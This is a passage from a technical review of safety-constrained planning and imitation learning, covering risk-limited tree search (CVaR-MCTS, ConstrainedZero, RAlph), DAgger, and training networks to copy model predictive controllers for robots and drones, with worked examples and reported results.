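When a single bad outcome matters more than the average, a designer can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. Suppose a failure is a loss of 1 and a success is a loss of 0. The coin toss fails in 10% of episodes, so the worst 10% are all failures and their average loss is 1. To lower that average to 0.1, the agent could fail in only 1% of episodes. It could then play A 5% of the time, for a reward of 4.3.

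Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, build this into a planner called CVaR-MCTS. Like CC-POMCP, it adjusts a penalty weight during the search, but it applies this weight to the estimated tail cost and gives each node its own weight and limit. A second version, W-MCTS, adds to the estimate a safety margin that shrinks as the search visits a node more often.

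In a highway driving simulation, W-MCTS earned a reward of 0.836 with a tail cost of 0.236. CVaR-MCTS had a reward of 0.763 and a tail cost of 0.298, compared with 0.535 and 0.563 for C-MCTS and 0.414 and 0.695 for ordinary tree search. The limit was 0.2 per step over 20 steps, or 4 in total, but it is unclear whether the reported costs are totals or averages per step. All four methods kept well within the limit if the costs are totals, but none did if they are averages.

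*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents two newer planners that make risk the objective and have no separate cost limit. They store a whole distribution of returns for each action. The paper compares a sure return of 5 with an even chance of 10 or 0. Both options have a mean of 5, but the worst half of outcomes averages 5 for the sure return and 0 for the gamble. On benchmarks built around such choices, the planners had better worst-case returns and fewer catastrophes than ordinary search, which remained competitive on average return.

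Tree search needs a risk measure that can be broken down into a calculation for each step, and the CVaR of a whole episode can't be. Trinh and colleagues therefore reapply CVaR at every step, so their planner optimises something different from the tail of the episode's total. In *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) use the entropic risk measure, (1/β) ln E[exp(β × cost)], which they describe as the only one that breaks down this way. With β = 5, a 10% chance of a cost of 1 counts as 0.55. The designer must still choose β, which is again a weight to tune.

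### What the guarantees assume

Each of these planners comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the conditions are demanding.

| Planner | Guarantee | Simulator | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-POMCP | the price approaches its best value | draws samples from the true dynamics | unlimited, with a fresh tree after each price change |
| Threshold UCT | expected cost at most Δ + ε, if a safe policy exists | draws samples from the true dynamics, with finitely many states | enough at every move, with no number given |
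| C-MCTS | training ends with a planner that meets the limit in the accurate simulator | accurate enough to stand in for reality | unlimited in each training round |
| CVaR-MCTS | tail cost at most ε above the limit, with probability 1 − δ, if the estimate is within the limit | draws samples from the true dynamics | at least N visits to every internal node |
| Trinh and colleagues' planners | error in the root's value shrinks like 1/√n | bounded rewards, finitely many outcomes per action | n, so halving the error takes four times as many |

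Santos and colleagues prove a similar 1/√n rate, but their bound grows exponentially with β, so greater caution can require many more simulations.

The experiments fell well short of these conditions. Threshold UCT ran fewer than 400 simulations per move in Manhattan, which has about 10²¹ states. For CVaR-MCTS with a single cost, Zhang and colleagues give

N ≥ 4 ln(2/δ) / ((1 − α)² ε²)

where 1 − α is the share of worst outcomes. For the worst 10%, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 148,000 visits to every internal node. The proof also relies on an inequality for independent samples, whereas a tree search changes its behaviour as it learns. The guarantee for W-MCTS has a different weakness. Its probability is at least 1 − 2/T² − 2exp(−2ε₀²), where T is the number of simulations and ε₀ sets the width of the margin. With ε₀ = 1 the bound never rises above 73%, however long the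 search runs.

### What is lost by copying the most likely action

Suppose a network learns from a planner that plays A and B with equal probability. If the network learns both probabilities and samples its actions from them, it earns 7 and fails 10% of the time, as the planner does. If it learns only the planner's most likely action, tiny estimation errors decide the outcome. When the search gives A 51%, the network always plays A and fails 20% of the time, twice the limit. When the search gives A 49%, the network always plays B and earns 4. The same thing happens if the network learns the right probabilities but the finished system always takes the most likely action.

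With a looser limit of 0.15, the best mixture plays A 75% of the time, so a policy that copies only the planner's top action always plays A and always breaks the limit. The usual measure of imitation, agreement with the planner's top action, would not reveal this because the two always agree. States where the planner has to randomise may also be rare. Lee and colleagues note that an optimal policy needs at most one randomisation for each cost limit, so a network could match the planner's probabilities almost everywhere and still get them wrong in the few states that determine whether it stays within the limit.

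Planners that do not randomise avoid this problem. A network can copy C-MCTS's choice of B without losing anything. ConstrainedZero, a learning method that limits the probability of failure, also computes deterministic policies. By contrast, RAlph extends RAMCP, which does randomise.

There is also a case against mixing actions at all. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the term "stochastic self-destruction" for cases where an optimal policy chooses to exceed the cost limit in some situations even though a compliant action is available. The paper attributes this behavior to defining the problem with a limit on the average cost, not to the algorithms that solve it. Over 1,000 episodes, the coin toss would produce about 100 failures, all in the roughly 500 episodes where the agent played A. If each episode involves a different patient or passenger,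 a designer may prefer to apply the limit to every decision. The agent must then always play B, and copying the most likely action is as safe as using the planner.

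## Training a network on the results of constrained tree search

A planner that searches within a safety limit can supply training examples for a network, and the network can then improve the planner's next search. DeepMind used this loop, without a safety limit, to train AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

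### The loop of search and learning

AlphaZero's network has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head estimates the result of the game. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays against itself and chooses every move by Monte Carlo tree search. The search favours moves that the policy head rates highly, and it uses the value head to evaluate new positions where older programs played random moves to the end.
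2. For each position, the program records how the search divided its visits among the moves, and later adds the result of the game.
3. The policy head learns to predict the division of visits and the value head learns to predict the result. The next games use the updated network.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) writes the policy target as

π(a | s) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

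where N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a and τ is a temperature. If three moves receive 60, 30 and 10 visits, the target is 60%, 30% and 10% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 it sharpens to 78%, 20% and 2%, and as τ approaches 0 the most visited move takes everything.

The network improves only where the search disagrees with it, for example because a move that looked promising allows a strong reply. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's preferences produce many positions but little new information. This limits how far rollouts can be reduced, despite the Pommerman finding that a network can learn sooner from a faster planner with fewer rollouts.

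Anthony, Tian and Barber described the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and called it expert iteration. The network is an apprentice that learns to imitate an expert, the search, much as in DAgger, except that the expert also improves each round.

### Adding a failure head

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) adds a third head to the network, which predicts the probability of failure. The designer sets a target Δ₀, the highest acceptable probability that an episode contains any failure. The agent cannot observe its exact state, so it plans with a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. The network receives a summary of this belief, such as its mean and spread. The method extends *BetaZero* (2023), which applied the AlphaZero loop to problems where the agent cannot observe its exact state, but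 handled failure by subtracting a penalty from the reward.

For each step t of an episode, the program stores the belief, the search's action distribution πₜ, the discounted reward gₜ from that step on, and a label eₜ. The label is 1 if a failure happens at step t or later and 0 otherwise. If P, v and p are the outputs of the three heads, training minimises the sum of three losses, plus a small penalty on large network weights:

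- Policy: −Σₐ πₜ(a) log P(a)
- Value: (gₜ − v)², or |gₜ − v|
- Failure: −eₜ log p − (1 − eₜ) log(1 − p)

Each episode either fails or doesn't, but the failure loss trains the network to predict a probability of failure. If 5 of 100 episodes that pass through similar beliefs end in failure, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.05. The loss is largest when a confident prediction is wrong. For example, a prediction of 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6 if the episode fails and 0.01 if it does not.

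The policy target also differs from AlphaZero's. It combines the visits with the estimated reward Q of each action, and it leaves out actions whose estimated failure probability F is above a threshold Δ′:

π(b, a) ∝ ( exp Q(b, a) / Σ exp Q × N(b, a) / Σ N )^(1/τ), subject to F(b, a) ≤ Δ′(b)

Searching over beliefs takes a lot of computation, so the trees are small, and Moss and colleagues use both numbers to get as much information as possible from each tree.

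In an invented example, a robot must cross a yard where forklifts drive. The search has run 100 simulations, and the threshold is 0.01.

| Action | Estimated reward Q | Visits | Estimated failure F | Policy target (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross directly | 1.0 | 10 | 0.040 | 0% |
| Take the marked path | 0.8 | 60 | 0.008 | 78% |
| Wait | 0.2 | 30 | 0.001 | 22% |

### Estimating risk inside the tree

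Let p be the probability that an action causes an immediate failure and p′ the probability of a failure later on. When the search reaches a new node, the failure head supplies p′. If the two events are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

p + p′ − pp′ = p + (1 − p)p′

The formula also holds without independence if p′ is the probability of failing later given that the first step was safe. Moss and colleagues add a discount δ, which gives p + δ(1 − p)p′. With p = 0.01, p′ = 0.05 and δ = 1, the result is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595. With δ = 0.9, it falls to about 0.0546. A discount below 1 therefore understates the total probability of failure, which the designer wants to limit.

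The search passes this number up the tree and keeps a running average for each action:

F(b, a) ← F(b, a) + (p_total − F(b, a)) / N(b, a)

where p_total is the result of the formula above for the latest simulation. The average covers whatever the planner does next in its simulations, including any further risks it takes. This avoids the shield's problem of two acceptable shortcuts adding up to an unacceptable route, as long as the agent later behaves as it did in the simulations.

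At each node, the search takes the action with the highest value of

Q̄(b, a) + c · P(b, a) · √N(b) / (1 + N(b, a)), subject to F(b, a) ≤ Δ′(b)

Q̄ is the estimated reward rescaled to between 0 and 1. The other term, weighted by a constant c, favours actions to which the policy head assigns high probability and which the search has rarely tried.

### A threshold that can rise

A fixed threshold may leave no action to choose from, especially early in training, when the risk estimates are poor. In practice, the program multiplies an action's score by 1 if it meets the threshold and by 0 if it does not. When no action meets it, every score is 0 and the choice is arbitrary. Moss and colleagues therefore let the threshold move, with a rule they adapted from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping the error rate of predictions near a chosen level. Each belief in the tree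 has its own threshold Δ(b):

1. Start with Δ(b) = Δ₀.
2. After each update of F for an action, compare it with Δ(b). If F is higher, raise Δ(b) by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a step size. Otherwise lower it by ηΔ₀.
3. Keep Δ(b) between the lowest and highest F of the actions tried so far, so that at least one of them is always available.
4. Select actions with Δ′(b) = max{Δ₀, Δ(b)}.

With a target of 0.01, each rise in the threshold is 99 times as large as each fall. But the step size in the main experiments was only 0.00001, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 would take about 1,000 rises in a row. Step 3 causes larger jumps. If the safest action tried so far has an estimated risk of 0.03, the threshold goes straight to 0.03.

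Because of step 4, the threshold used for selection never falls below the target and may rise above it. Taking the least dangerous option is sensible when every option is dangerous, but it means the algorithm does not guarantee the target, even if it is met in experiments. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation can lead to deviations when the estimates are approximate. They cite a convergence proof for the original method, but that proof does not bound the failure rate of episodes. The rises and falls in step 2 balance when F is above the threshold in a share Δ₀ of the updates, but this describes estimates during the search. In one of their tasks, larger step sizes led to riskier behaviour and higher reward.

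In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) object more generally to approximating a chance constraint with a network trained offline and an adaptive threshold, because the error caused by differences between simulated and real data is unknown, as is the size of network needed to remove the approximation error. Their planner deletes unsafe actions from the tree and removes their contributions from its averages. Whenever it stops, every action left in the tree satisfies the constraint. This assurance depends on running the search, so a policy acting alone would not have it.

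### What each head learned

Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on three tasks:

- **LightDark.** The agent moves up or down a line and must stop at the origin. Its position readings depend on its distance from a light at position 10, so a careful agent goes there first to find out where it is. Stopping in the wrong place is a failure. The target is 0.01.
- **Collision avoidance.** An aircraft changes its climb rate to avoid another aircraft, and loses reward for raising an alert or reversing a manoeuvre. A near collision is a failure. The target is 0.01.
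- **Carbon storage.** The agent decides where to drill, when to take measurements and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground. Any leak is a failure. The target is 0.05.

They also tested versions with parts removed, each for 100 episodes. Each cell below gives the share of episodes that failed, then the average return (total discounted reward).

| Version | LightDark | Collision avoidance | Carbon storage |
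|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Policy head alone | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |
| Value head, one step ahead | 0.72; 28.00 | 0.16; −0.20 | 0.38; 4.27 |
| Failure head, one step ahead | 0.80; 0.05 | 0.00; −1.62 | 0.00; 0.00 |

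With the search switched off, the policy head was about as safe as the full planner. It kept 99% of the planner's return in LightDark and 94% in carbon storage. It failed in one more carbon storage episode than the planner did, but 100 episodes are too few to establish a difference that small. Nothing checked the policy's actions during the test, so this is direct evidence that safety transferred from the search to the policy.

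The value head was far less safe, even with a one-step simulation of every action. ConstrainedZero leaves penalties for failure out of the reward, so in LightDark the value head had correctly learned that stopping immediately and risking failure has a higher discounted return than succeeding slowly. A correct stop earns 100, and the agent stopped correctly in 28 episodes, so its average return of exactly 28.00 means that it stopped immediately each time, before discounting could reduce the reward. The full planner succeeded in 99 episodes but had a lower average return because it took many steps to find out where it was.

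The failure head had the opposite problem. It avoided every leak in carbon storage but earned nothing, and in the aircraft task it incurred more than twice the full planner's penalty. In LightDark it was also unsafe, failing in 80% of episodes. Moss and colleagues do not explain this result. The tiny return shows that even the successful stops came very late, so the agent may have failed because it reached beliefs that were rare in the training data, where its risk estimates were poor.

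In the forklift example, an agent that considers only value crosses directly, and one that considers only failure waits. The search weighs reward and risk together, so its action distribution favors the marked path. A network trained to copy that distribution therefore needs no threshold of its own, whereas the value and failure heads each provide only part of the information needed for the decision.

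The experiment does not rule out using values to choose safe actions. Moss and colleagues did not test the obvious combination, which is to choose the highest-value action among those that the failure head rates below the threshold. Training the value head with penalties for failure would also make the policy more cautious, but the designer would have to find the right penalty. BetaZero works this way, and in LightDark its results with penalties from 10 to 1,000 fell short of ConstrainedZero's combination of safety and return.

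Removing the adaptive threshold made the agent much less safe, which is surprising because the change makes the rule stricter. This may be because the agent chooses arbitrarily when no action satisfies the rule, which would affect the training data as well as the test. Lee and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a planner that forbade every action whose estimated cost was too high.

Repeated rounds of search and training produced the safe behaviour. The policy head did not simply copy a planner that was safe from the start, since the search without a network failed in every carbon-storage episode.

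In the tests, the agent also always took the network's most likely action, which probably matters for safety. Suppose the search has excluded an action, but the network still gives it a probability of 2%. This adds only about 0.02 to the policy loss, whether the action is fatal or merely slow. An agent that always takes the most likely action will never take this one, but an agent that samples from the network's probabilities has a 64% chance of taking it at least once in 50 such decisions.

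### A case where copying lost more

Copying a search does not always work this well. In *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) studied a version of Pac-Man in which the player must eat all the food on a grid while ghosts move at random. For each move, a model checker (a program that calculates probabilities from an exact description of the game) found the best achievable chance of avoiding the ghosts for the next 8 steps. Leaving the food out of this calculation made it practical by reducing the number of states from about 10¹⁶ to 10⁷.

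The calculation took 8 seconds per decision, so they trained a network to predict its results in 3 milliseconds. They used a form of DAgger that adds a state to the training data only if the network's prediction there is off by more than 0.2. After five rounds, following the network's advice kept Pac-Man safe for 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% for the exact advice. If the risk were the same at every step, it would be 0.18% per step with the network and 0.12% with the exact advice, so a small increase in risk at each step would be enough to produce the 12-point gap.

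They then used the network's output at every node of a tree search, which won 87% of its games, and trained a second network to imitate the entire search. The second network won 64% without any search. This is better than the 55% of ordinary tree search, but the drop from 87% is much larger than the drop for ConstrainedZero's policy head.

The choice of training states mattered even more. When trained on the same number of examples from randomly generated states, the imitating network won only 15% of games, and the safety network kept Pac-Man safe in 18%. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that random states rarely include the few decisions that determine a game's outcome.

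ConstrainedZero's loss may be smaller because its network and search developed together, so the search already concentrated on actions that the network favoured. Its tasks may also be easier to represent. In LightDark, the network receives just two numbers, the mean and spread of the estimated position. Neither study tests these explanations.

### Sampling actions through a linear program

ConstrainedZero rejects any action above its threshold, even when an occasional use of that action would keep the overall risk within the limit. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, allow such mixtures. Their planner, RAlph, also predicts action probabilities, reward and risk, and uses the predictions to evaluate new nodes. After building the tree, it solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the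 objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the probabilities x_h of reaching each node h, and the program must

maximise Σ x_h · (reward on the way to h + discounted prediction of later reward)
subject to Σ x_h · r_h ≤ Δ

Both sums are over the leaves of the tree, and r_h is the predicted risk at each leaf. Further constraints make the probabilities consistent with the structure of the tree. RAlph then samples its next action from the solution.

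In an example from the paper, action *a* destroys the agent half the time and otherwise leaves it in a state with a predicted risk of 0.4, for a total risk of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Action *b* has a risk of 0.1 but earns no reward. Under a limit of 0.6, the linear program assigns *a* probability 5/6, which brings the overall risk to exactly 0.6. A rule that judges each action separately would always choose *b*.

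After each step, RAlph updates the limit. If the agent commits to *a* and survives, it has used 0.5 of the allowed 0.6. The remaining 0.1 applies only to the half of cases in which it survives, so its new limit is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. ConstrainedZero instead starts from Δ₀ at every decision. RAlph's update is optimistic because it assumes that the agent would have taken as little risk as possible in the outcomes that did not occur, which can make the limit too high for the outcome that did. If no solution meets the limit, RAlph raises it to the lowest risk achievable in the tree.

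Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with RAMCP, which uses a similar linear program but learns nothing between episodes. They ran up to 1,000 episodes of each configuration in mazes with gold and traps, and in a gambling task where the agent fails if it loses all its money.

| Task | Risk limit | RAMCP: risk; reward | RAlph: risk; reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze (20 states) | 0.1 | 0.082; 30.78 | 0.094; 46.78 |
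| Larger maze (1,136 states) | 0.1 | 0.649; 93.18 | 0.001; 281.72 |
| Gambling (50 states) | 0.05 | 0.234; 17.78 | 0.035; 23.32 |

RAlph also kept its risk to 0.062, under a limit of 0.1, in a maze with 6.5 million states. Without a limit, it earned slightly less (1,276 against 1,311) and failed more often. Brázdil and colleagues observed that a tight limit can speed up learning, because the agent spends less time exploring risky paths that aren't useful.

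These results show that learning makes the planner safer, but they do not test a policy without the planner. RAlph's predictor is a lookup table with one entry per state, and Brázdil and colleagues note that the method loses its formal guarantees when it uses the predictor. The table also averages the mixtures of actions from all visits to a state, even though the right mixture depends on how much of the risk budget remains. A policy that copied this average would be too cautious on some visits and too reckless on others. To act without the planner, it would need the remaining budget as an input and a way to update it. It would also have to sample its actions, as the earlier example of mixing two actions showed, and small errors in its probabilities would then lead to real risks.

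### Which parts of the tree to learn from

The simplest training target from a search tree is the action that the search finally chose. Anthony and colleagues compared this target with the full distribution over moves. The two networks predicted moves about equally well, but the one trained on the full distribution was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against the other. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts all mistakes equally. If the search splits its visits 51 to 49 between two moves, a network that reverses the two numbers increases its loss by less than 0.001. If the split is 95 to 5, the same reversal adds about 2.6. Training on the full distribution therefore gives more weight to decisions where one move received far more visits than the others.

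Another choice is whether to learn from the whole tree or only from the branches that succeeded. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a robot arm that packs shelves and stacks objects. Their method, DISCO, runs tree search in a physics simulator, trains a policy and a value function on the trees, and searches again with the improved networks.

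| Policy trained on | Examples | Success in later search |
|---|---|---|
| Every action the robot could physically carry out | 8,655 | 52.8% ± 38.9 |
| Only actions in successful plans | 1,868 | 32.3% ± 24.9 |

Saha and colleagues attribute the difference to useful partial plans that the smaller set leaves out. But the larger set also had more than four times as many examples, and the wide margins of error overlap, so the result is suggestive at best. It concerns task success, not safety, and a policy that proposes actions to a search rather than acting alone.

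DISCO trains a deliberately broad policy that learns which actions are possible, and a value function that learns to rank them. The value target for an action is the share of branch ends below it that reached the goal, so an action with 3 successes among 4 branch ends gets 0.75. Targets based on more branch ends get more weight in training. On new shelf-packing tasks, two rounds of training raised the policy's success rate from 13.3% to 46.7% when it acted alone. When the value function chose among the policy's proposals, the success rate reached 80%. ConstrainedZero's policy head did not require a value function to rank its proposals, because its training target already contained the search's ranking of the actions.

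Training on every feasible action would be dangerous for a policy that must be safe on its own. Driving into the forklifts' path is physically possible, so the network would learn to propose it. Restricting the data to successful plans does not solve the problem when outcomes are random. If an action fails 20% of the time, the other 80% of attempts can still end in success, and a network trained only on those would have no examples of the action failing. Saha and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their simulator is deterministic. Successful plans also contain few examples of the situations just before a failure, where the choice of action matters most.

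ConstrainedZero keeps failed episodes in its training data and uses their outcomes to train the failure head. It trains the policy head to match the distribution that the search recommended at each step, whether or not the episode later failed. The policy head therefore isn't trained to favor a risky action just because it happened to succeed, and it still learns from sound decisions in episodes that failed through bad luck.

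## Imitating a model predictive controller

The networks trained on tree search chose among a handful of actions. A robot arm, however, needs an exact torque for each motor many times a second, and engineers usually plan such continuous commands with model predictive control (MPC). MPC includes safety limits as explicit constraints, so it gives a network cautious commands to imitate, but it can be too slow to run on the robot. A network that imitates MPC is much faster, but it has no explicit constraints and learns about the limits only from the commands that MPC computed under them.

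### From optimiser to network

In *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues (2022) built such a copy for a simulated arm with three joints and two flexible links. Flexible arms can be lighter and safer around people, but they swing after every movement. To predict the swinging, the optimiser's model divides each flexible link into rigid segments joined by springs. The controller was unstable with no segments or one, and unacceptably slow with ten. Five segments took almost three times as long to compute as two and performed little better. The optimiser in the final version of the study used three segments.

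The network learns to imitate the optimiser using DAgger, with the optimiser as the expert. The training data started with 100 demonstrations by the optimiser. Another 500 came from rounds of relabelling, in which the optimiser supplied torques for states the network had reached on its own. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's torques and the optimiser's. The network's inputs are the estimated state of the arm, the current and desired positions of its tip, and the positions of a wall and the ground.

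Relabelling can fail when the planner has constraints. A partly trained network may push the arm into a state from which no plan satisfies every limit, for example with its tip already past the wall, and the solver then has no action for the network to copy. Mamedov and colleagues let a plan break a limit at a high penalty, so there is always a least bad torque to copy. *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* (Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues, 2022) uses the optimiser's action for the nearest permitted state.

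### How small errors grow

Suppose a cloned network picks a wrong action with probability ε per step, measured on states from the expert's own runs, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the network somewhere unfamiliar and it fails at every step from then on. A mistake at step t of an episode with T steps can then cost T − t + 1, so the expected extra cost is at most

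Σₜ ε (T − t + 1) = ε T(T + 1) / 2

Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples this number. Ross and colleagues give the bound in the simpler form T²ε, and point to problems where the cost actually grows as T².

The bound is much lower for a policy whose error rate is ε on the states it reaches itself, which are the states DAgger trains on. Ross and colleagues prove that its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

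In a constructed example, a cart makes 100 decisions on its way to a parking spot near a wall. Performance is measured by the number of steps the cart spends against the wall, and the expert never touches it. With ε = 0.001, the bound for plain copying is about 5 steps against the wall per episode, or 20 if the journey takes 200 steps. If the expert can always free the cart within 3 steps, u is 3, and the other bound is 0.3 steps for the short journey and 0.6 for the long one. The probability of touching the wall at all is therefore at most 30% for the short journey and 60% for the long one.

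To come within a constant of this bound, DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and the designer must then test the policies from all the rounds and pick the best. The error rate may also be higher than in plain copying, because one network has to fit the states from every round. The larger problem for safety is that some mistakes cannot be undone. If the cart jams when it hits the wall, even a perfect expert cannot free it, so u can be as large as T and the advantage over plain copying disappears. Relabelling therefore helps most with mistakes that the expert can still correct, so the expert needs to keep some distance from the wall.

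### From action error to a safety margin

Counting mistakes makes sense when the choice is between left and right. A network that outputs torques almost never gets them exactly correct, so the size of its errors matters more than their number. Ahn and colleagues work out how much distance these errors require when the system is linear, meaning the next state is xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ for fixed matrices A and B.

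An error in the copied action shifts the next state by some amount wₜ. Suppose this shift is never larger than e. The expert responds to any deviation from its plan with a correction, given by a matrix K, so the deviation zₜ develops as

zₜ₊₁ = (A + BK) zₜ + wₜ

The expert is stable if the effect of an old shift dies away. More precisely, after k steps no more than τρᵏ of it remains, where ρ is below 1 and the constant τ allows for some growth at the start. Adding up the remains of all earlier shifts gives

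‖zₜ‖ ≤ τe (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = τe / (1 − ρ)

The deviation stays below this number however long the episode lasts. If the expert's plan stays at least that far from every limit, the copy cannot cross any of them. The plan must also leave some motor power unused for the corrections.

In the cart example, suppose the copy's errors shift the cart by up to 2 mm per step, always towards the wall, and τ is 1.

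| Share of a deviation that remains after one step (ρ) | Deviation after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the expert corrects) | 9 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.0 (no correction) | 20 mm | 60 mm | none |
| 1.1 (deviations grow) | 32 mm | 329 mm | none |

This copy is therefore safe if the expert corrects a fifth of any deviation at each step and always plans to stay 10 mm from the wall. If the errors were 3 mm, the cart could drift 15 mm and safety would no longer be guaranteed, although the cart would hit the wall only if most of the errors pointed the same way. Slower correction requires a wider margin. At ρ = 0.98, the margin would be 100 mm, and the cart could no longer park close to the wall.

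The guarantee holds only if the copy's error is small at every state it visits, and a low average error in training does not ensure this. Ahn and colleagues train a separate network for each time step on the states that the earlier networks lead to, so each network trains on the kind of states it will be used in. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, the resulting controller has at most a small probability δ, chosen by the designer, of breaking a constraint. The number of demonstrations in their bound grows as 1/(eδ²), so reducing δ tenfold requires about a hundred times as many. The proof also assumes a linear system without noise and a type of network that can represent the expert exactly.

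Their simulations show how much the choice of training states can matter. In an unstable system with three state variables, plain copying from 900 demonstrations had more than 40 times the optimiser's cost, while their method stayed below 1.2 times. With five variables, plain copying had more than 240 times the optimiser's cost, while their method, using half as many demonstrations, stayed below 1.13 times. The two methods differed little with two variables, so success on a small problem is weak evidence that plain copying will work on a larger one.

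### The flexible arm near a wall

The flexible arm is nonlinear and its sensors are noisy, so no such proof applies. Mamedov and colleagues gave the optimiser a rule-of-thumb margin and measured the results in simulation, with goals placed near obstacles. They compared the copy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learned by trial and error without a model. SAC's reward was the negative distance to the goal, with a penalty for violating the limits around the wall and ground.

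They also tested both networks with a safety filter, which is itself a small MPC. It looks for the torque closest to the network's proposal that still allows a safe plan. It uses a shorter horizon and only one segment per flexible link. That model was too crude to control the arm but good enough to check another controller's commands. Finally, they made the simulated arm 10% less stiff without adjusting any of the controllers.

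| Controller | Violations with the correct stiffness | Effect of the 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | fewest | performance stays high |
| DAgger copy | more than the optimiser, fewer than SAC | more violations |
| SAC | most | more violations |
| DAgger copy with filter | close to the optimiser | little change |
| SAC with filter | far fewer, but not eliminated | little change |

The copy had therefore reproduced only some of the optimiser's caution. It reached the goal less accurately than the optimiser but more accurately than SAC. The comparison with SAC somewhat favours imitation, because Mamedov and colleagues did not tune the reward, and a better penalty might have made SAC safer. Among five ways of imitating the optimiser, including plain copying, DAgger brought the arm closest to its goals.

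The 10% stiffness error probably made the learned copy perform worse because a softer arm swings into states that were rare in the copy's training data. The optimiser also used the wrong stiffness, but it computed a new plan from the arm's actual state, under the same limits.

The filtered copy is the safest of the fast controllers, but its low number of violations is not evidence of transfer, because a planner was still running. The filter also reduced accuracy and added computing time. In the first version of the study, the optimiser took an average of 11.8 milliseconds per command, and the network and filter together took 3.6. The final version reports an eightfold reduction.

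### Training on states inside the margin

The training data for the copy of the flexible arm's controller included few disturbances. Applying random disturbances during training can remedy this, but it takes many more runs and may be impractical on a real machine. Robust tube MPC can provide examples with fewer runs, because it already calculates where disturbances could take the system.

Robust tube MPC begins with an assumption about the largest disturbance, such as a gust of a certain strength. From this it computes a tube, the set of all deviations from the plan that such disturbances can cause while the correction K is acting. It then tightens the limits by the width of the tube and plans a path x̄ with commands ū as if there were no disturbance. The command it sends is

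u = ū + K(x − x̄)

The real state x then stays inside the tube around x̄ as long as the disturbance is no larger than assumed. The tube is the margin from the cart example, except that it covers wind or model error as well as the copying error. Ahn and colleagues use this kind of controller as their expert.

*Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses the tube to make training data. At each step of a demonstration, the method picks extra states on the boundary of a box around the tube and computes the command for each from the formula above. Each extra example needs only a matrix multiplication, because the optimiser has already found x̄ and ū. For the cart, a single solution would supply commands for positions 10 mm ahead of the plan and 10 mm behind it.

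A small network was trained to fly a simulated multirotor drone along a figure of eight for 7 seconds. The training had no wind, but the test included forces of roughly 25% to 30% of the drone's weight. A flight counted as a success if the drone never violated a limit on its state.

| Training method | Success in wind after 20–30 demonstrations | Demonstrations before success first reached 100% |
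|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | under 1% | never |
| DAgger | 98% | 7 |
| Plain copying, random disturbances in training | 95% | 14 |
| DAgger, random disturbances in training | 100% | 10 |
| Plain copying, extra states from the tube | 100% | 1 |
| DAgger, extra states from the tube | 100% | 1 |

A single demonstration has 70 steps, and the drone's state has eight variables. Taking one extra state from the centre of each side of the box gives 16 per step, or 1,120 extra examples. Using every corner gives 256 per step, but the resulting networks matched the expert's actions less closely, possibly because they were too small for so much data.

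The method also reduces a risk of DAgger, which normally lets a partly trained network act, because the expert flies the first demonstration and no more are needed. Tagliabue and colleagues trained a policy on one simulated demonstration and tested it on a real drone. The drone stayed on its figure of eight at up to 3 metres per second in the wind from three leaf blowers. On a laptop, the network took 0.25 milliseconds to compute each command and the optimiser took 55.3, though part of the gap may be because they ran in different software.

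The tube covers only the disturbances the designer assumed, and the simulated wind in the test came from the same range. A stronger gust could push the drone out of the tube, into states where neither the optimiser's guarantee nor the extra training data applies. The tube also matters less when the mismatch is mild. In a second test, where the drone's air resistance differed from the training value, every method reached 100%, although the tube methods again needed one demonstration and the others needed 6 to 9.

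### Smoothing the expert near its limits

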